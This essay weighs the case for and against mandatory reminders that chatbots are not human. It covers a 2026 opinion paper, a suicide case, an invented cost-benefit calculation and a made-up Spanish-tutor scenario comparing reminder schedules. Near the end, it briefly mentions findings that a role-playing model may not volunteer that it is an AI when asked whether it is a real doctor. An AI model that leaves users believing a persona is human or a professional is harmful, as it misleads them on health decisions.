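Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media at Michigan State University, think the reminders may backfire. They made the argument in "Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky", published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026.

Part of the case against mandatory reminders is that many users already know they are talking to a chatbot. Laestadius warned against assuming that the reminders will greatly reduce the risks for people "who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation".

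Researchers also argue that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot can hurt them. If someone turned to a chatbot because they felt isolated, the reminder may add to their distress by stressing that their confidant is separate from them and of a different kind. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* quotes Campos-Castillo on the most serious case, a young person who died by suicide and had written, in a final message, of wanting to join the chatbot in its reality. That user seems to have known that the chatbot was not a human being in this world, so a reminder would not have corrected a mistaken belief about what it was, and might have emphasised the distance the user wanted to cross.

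The evidence for this is thin. The article is an opinion paper, and one message, however terrible, can't show that a reminder caused or worsened anything. The researchers don't claim it does. They expect the risk to depend on the subject of the conversation and to be lower when the exchange is less emotional, and they want studies of when to send reminders and when to pause them. According to MSUToday (2026), they also want to know how reminders affect emotional dependence and which phrasing works best.

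There is still a reasonable case for keeping reminders. The claim that users already know they are talking to an AI is strongest for people who chose a companion and remember choosing it. It is weaker for a child using a parent's account, or for a customer introduced to Anna by a company. Even people who knew at the start can lose track of the fact over months of conversation. The model can also lose relevant context. OpenAI notes that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long to process in full, the system drops part of the history and favours the newest material. The dropped part could include the message in which the user set up a character as a game, leaving the model with the role of a devoted partner but no indication that it was a game.

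Whether reminders do more good than harm depends on who uses the service. Let p be the share of users who have lost track of the fact that they are talking to an AI, and b the benefit of reminding one of them. Let q be the share whom a reminder would distress, and h the harm to each. The reminder is worth sending if:

p × b > q × h

Suppose that 3% of a companion app's users have lost track and that a reminder would distress 10%. Suppose also that a company's telephone persona has misled 30% of callers and that a reminder would distress 2%. (All four figures are invented.)

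Companion app: b must exceed 0.10 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 3.3 times h  
Telephone persona: b must exceed 0.02 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.07 times h

The telephone persona should almost certainly give the reminder. It is unclear whether the companion app should too, and nobody has measured the quantities that would settle the question. A single rule for every chatbot will probably be wrong for some of them.

Wording could change the balance by reducing h. OpenAI already discourages repeated phrases like "as a large language model", which it thinks users may find condescending. In one of its examples, a user feels a bit sad and asks how the assistant is. OpenAI rejects a reply in which the assistant pretends to be sad too, and also rejects one announcing that it is a large language model without feelings, which OpenAI considers neither natural nor empathetic. The approved reply is warm and turns the conversation back to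 the user. It doesn't falsely claim feelings, but it also doesn't remind the user that they are talking to an AI, so a service that has to do so would need a sentence that is both kind and clear. "I'm an AI, and I'm glad to keep talking. Is there someone nearby you could tell as well?" might be less hurtful than "Reminder: you are not talking to a human."

Laestadius suggests studying a pause in reminders when a user is upset, but this is harder to put into practice. The service would have to recognise distress reliably, and a company that profits from long conversations would have a reason to find it often. The users who most want to believe in the character might also be the ones who stop being told that it is an AI. A pause would be safer if it applied only to unprompted reminders, so that a user who sincerely asked whether the character was an AI would still get a straight answer. The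 researchers' argument doesn't require a chatbot to deny being an AI.

### A long voice session

An invented example shows where different notices would fall. Owen is learning Spanish with a voice app whose tutor, Lucía, is a persona with a home in Seville and opinions about football. The app's company chose Lucía. The session starts with "I'm Lucía, your AI tutor", and goes like this:

- At 0:40, Owen stops for dinner. He comes back at 1:20.
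- At 1:30, he asks Lucía to play a doctor so that he can practise medical vocabulary.
- At 1:50, still speaking to the doctor, he describes the tablets he really takes and asks whether he can have wine with them.
- At 1:52, he hesitates and asks, "Wait, are you a real doctor?"
- At 2:20, the session ends.

The most important moment is probably 1:50, when Owen might act on the answer.

| Schedule of notices | When Owen hears one | Time since the last notice at 1:50 |
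|---|---|---|
| Opening only | 0:00 | 110 minutes |
| Opening, then every three hours | 0:00 | 110 minutes |
| Opening, then every hour by the clock | 0:00 and 2:00 | 110 minutes |
| Opening, then after every hour of talking | 0:00 and 1:40 | 10 minutes |
| Opening, then after a break or change of role | 0:00, 1:20 and 1:30 | 20 minutes |

A reminder set for every three hours never comes, because the session is too short. An hourly reminder comes at 1:00, while Owen is away eating, and again eight minutes after he asks about the tablets. Counting only the time he spends talking works much better here, but partly by luck. If he had asked that question fifteen minutes sooner, the reminder would have come five minutes after it.

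The reminders tied to events are slightly older by 1:50, but they can address what Owen is likely to get wrong at each point. After dinner, he needs only a few words, such as "Lucía here, still your AI tutor". OpenAI tells its models to carry on where they left off after an accidental interruption, which suits someone who has just said goodbye to a neighbour better than someone returning from a forty-minute dinner. At 1:30, Owen may know that Lucía is an AI and still trust what the doctor says about medicine. Repeating "I'm an AI" on a timer would not correct that, so a more useful reminder would be "I'll play the doctor, but this is practice, so don't use it for your own health."

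Two reminders within ten minutes may annoy Owen, so the app could reasonably shorten the one after dinner. A reminder would be more useful at 1:50, when his practice turns into a real question about his health. If the model recognises the change and steps out of the role before answering, Owen may never need to ask whether the doctor is real. But the model may miss the change, because a learner's practice questions can sound very much like real ones.

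If he does ask, the answer has to correct two fictions: that Lucía is a doctor and that she is a person. "No, I'm not a doctor" would be true, but Owen could conclude that a real woman from Seville was only pretending to be one. Diep's neurosurgeon findings suggest that the app's company shouldn't assume its model will add that it is an AI. A full answer takes a few seconds: "No. I'm an AI language tutor, and I was playing a doctor. Please ask a pharmacist about the tablets."
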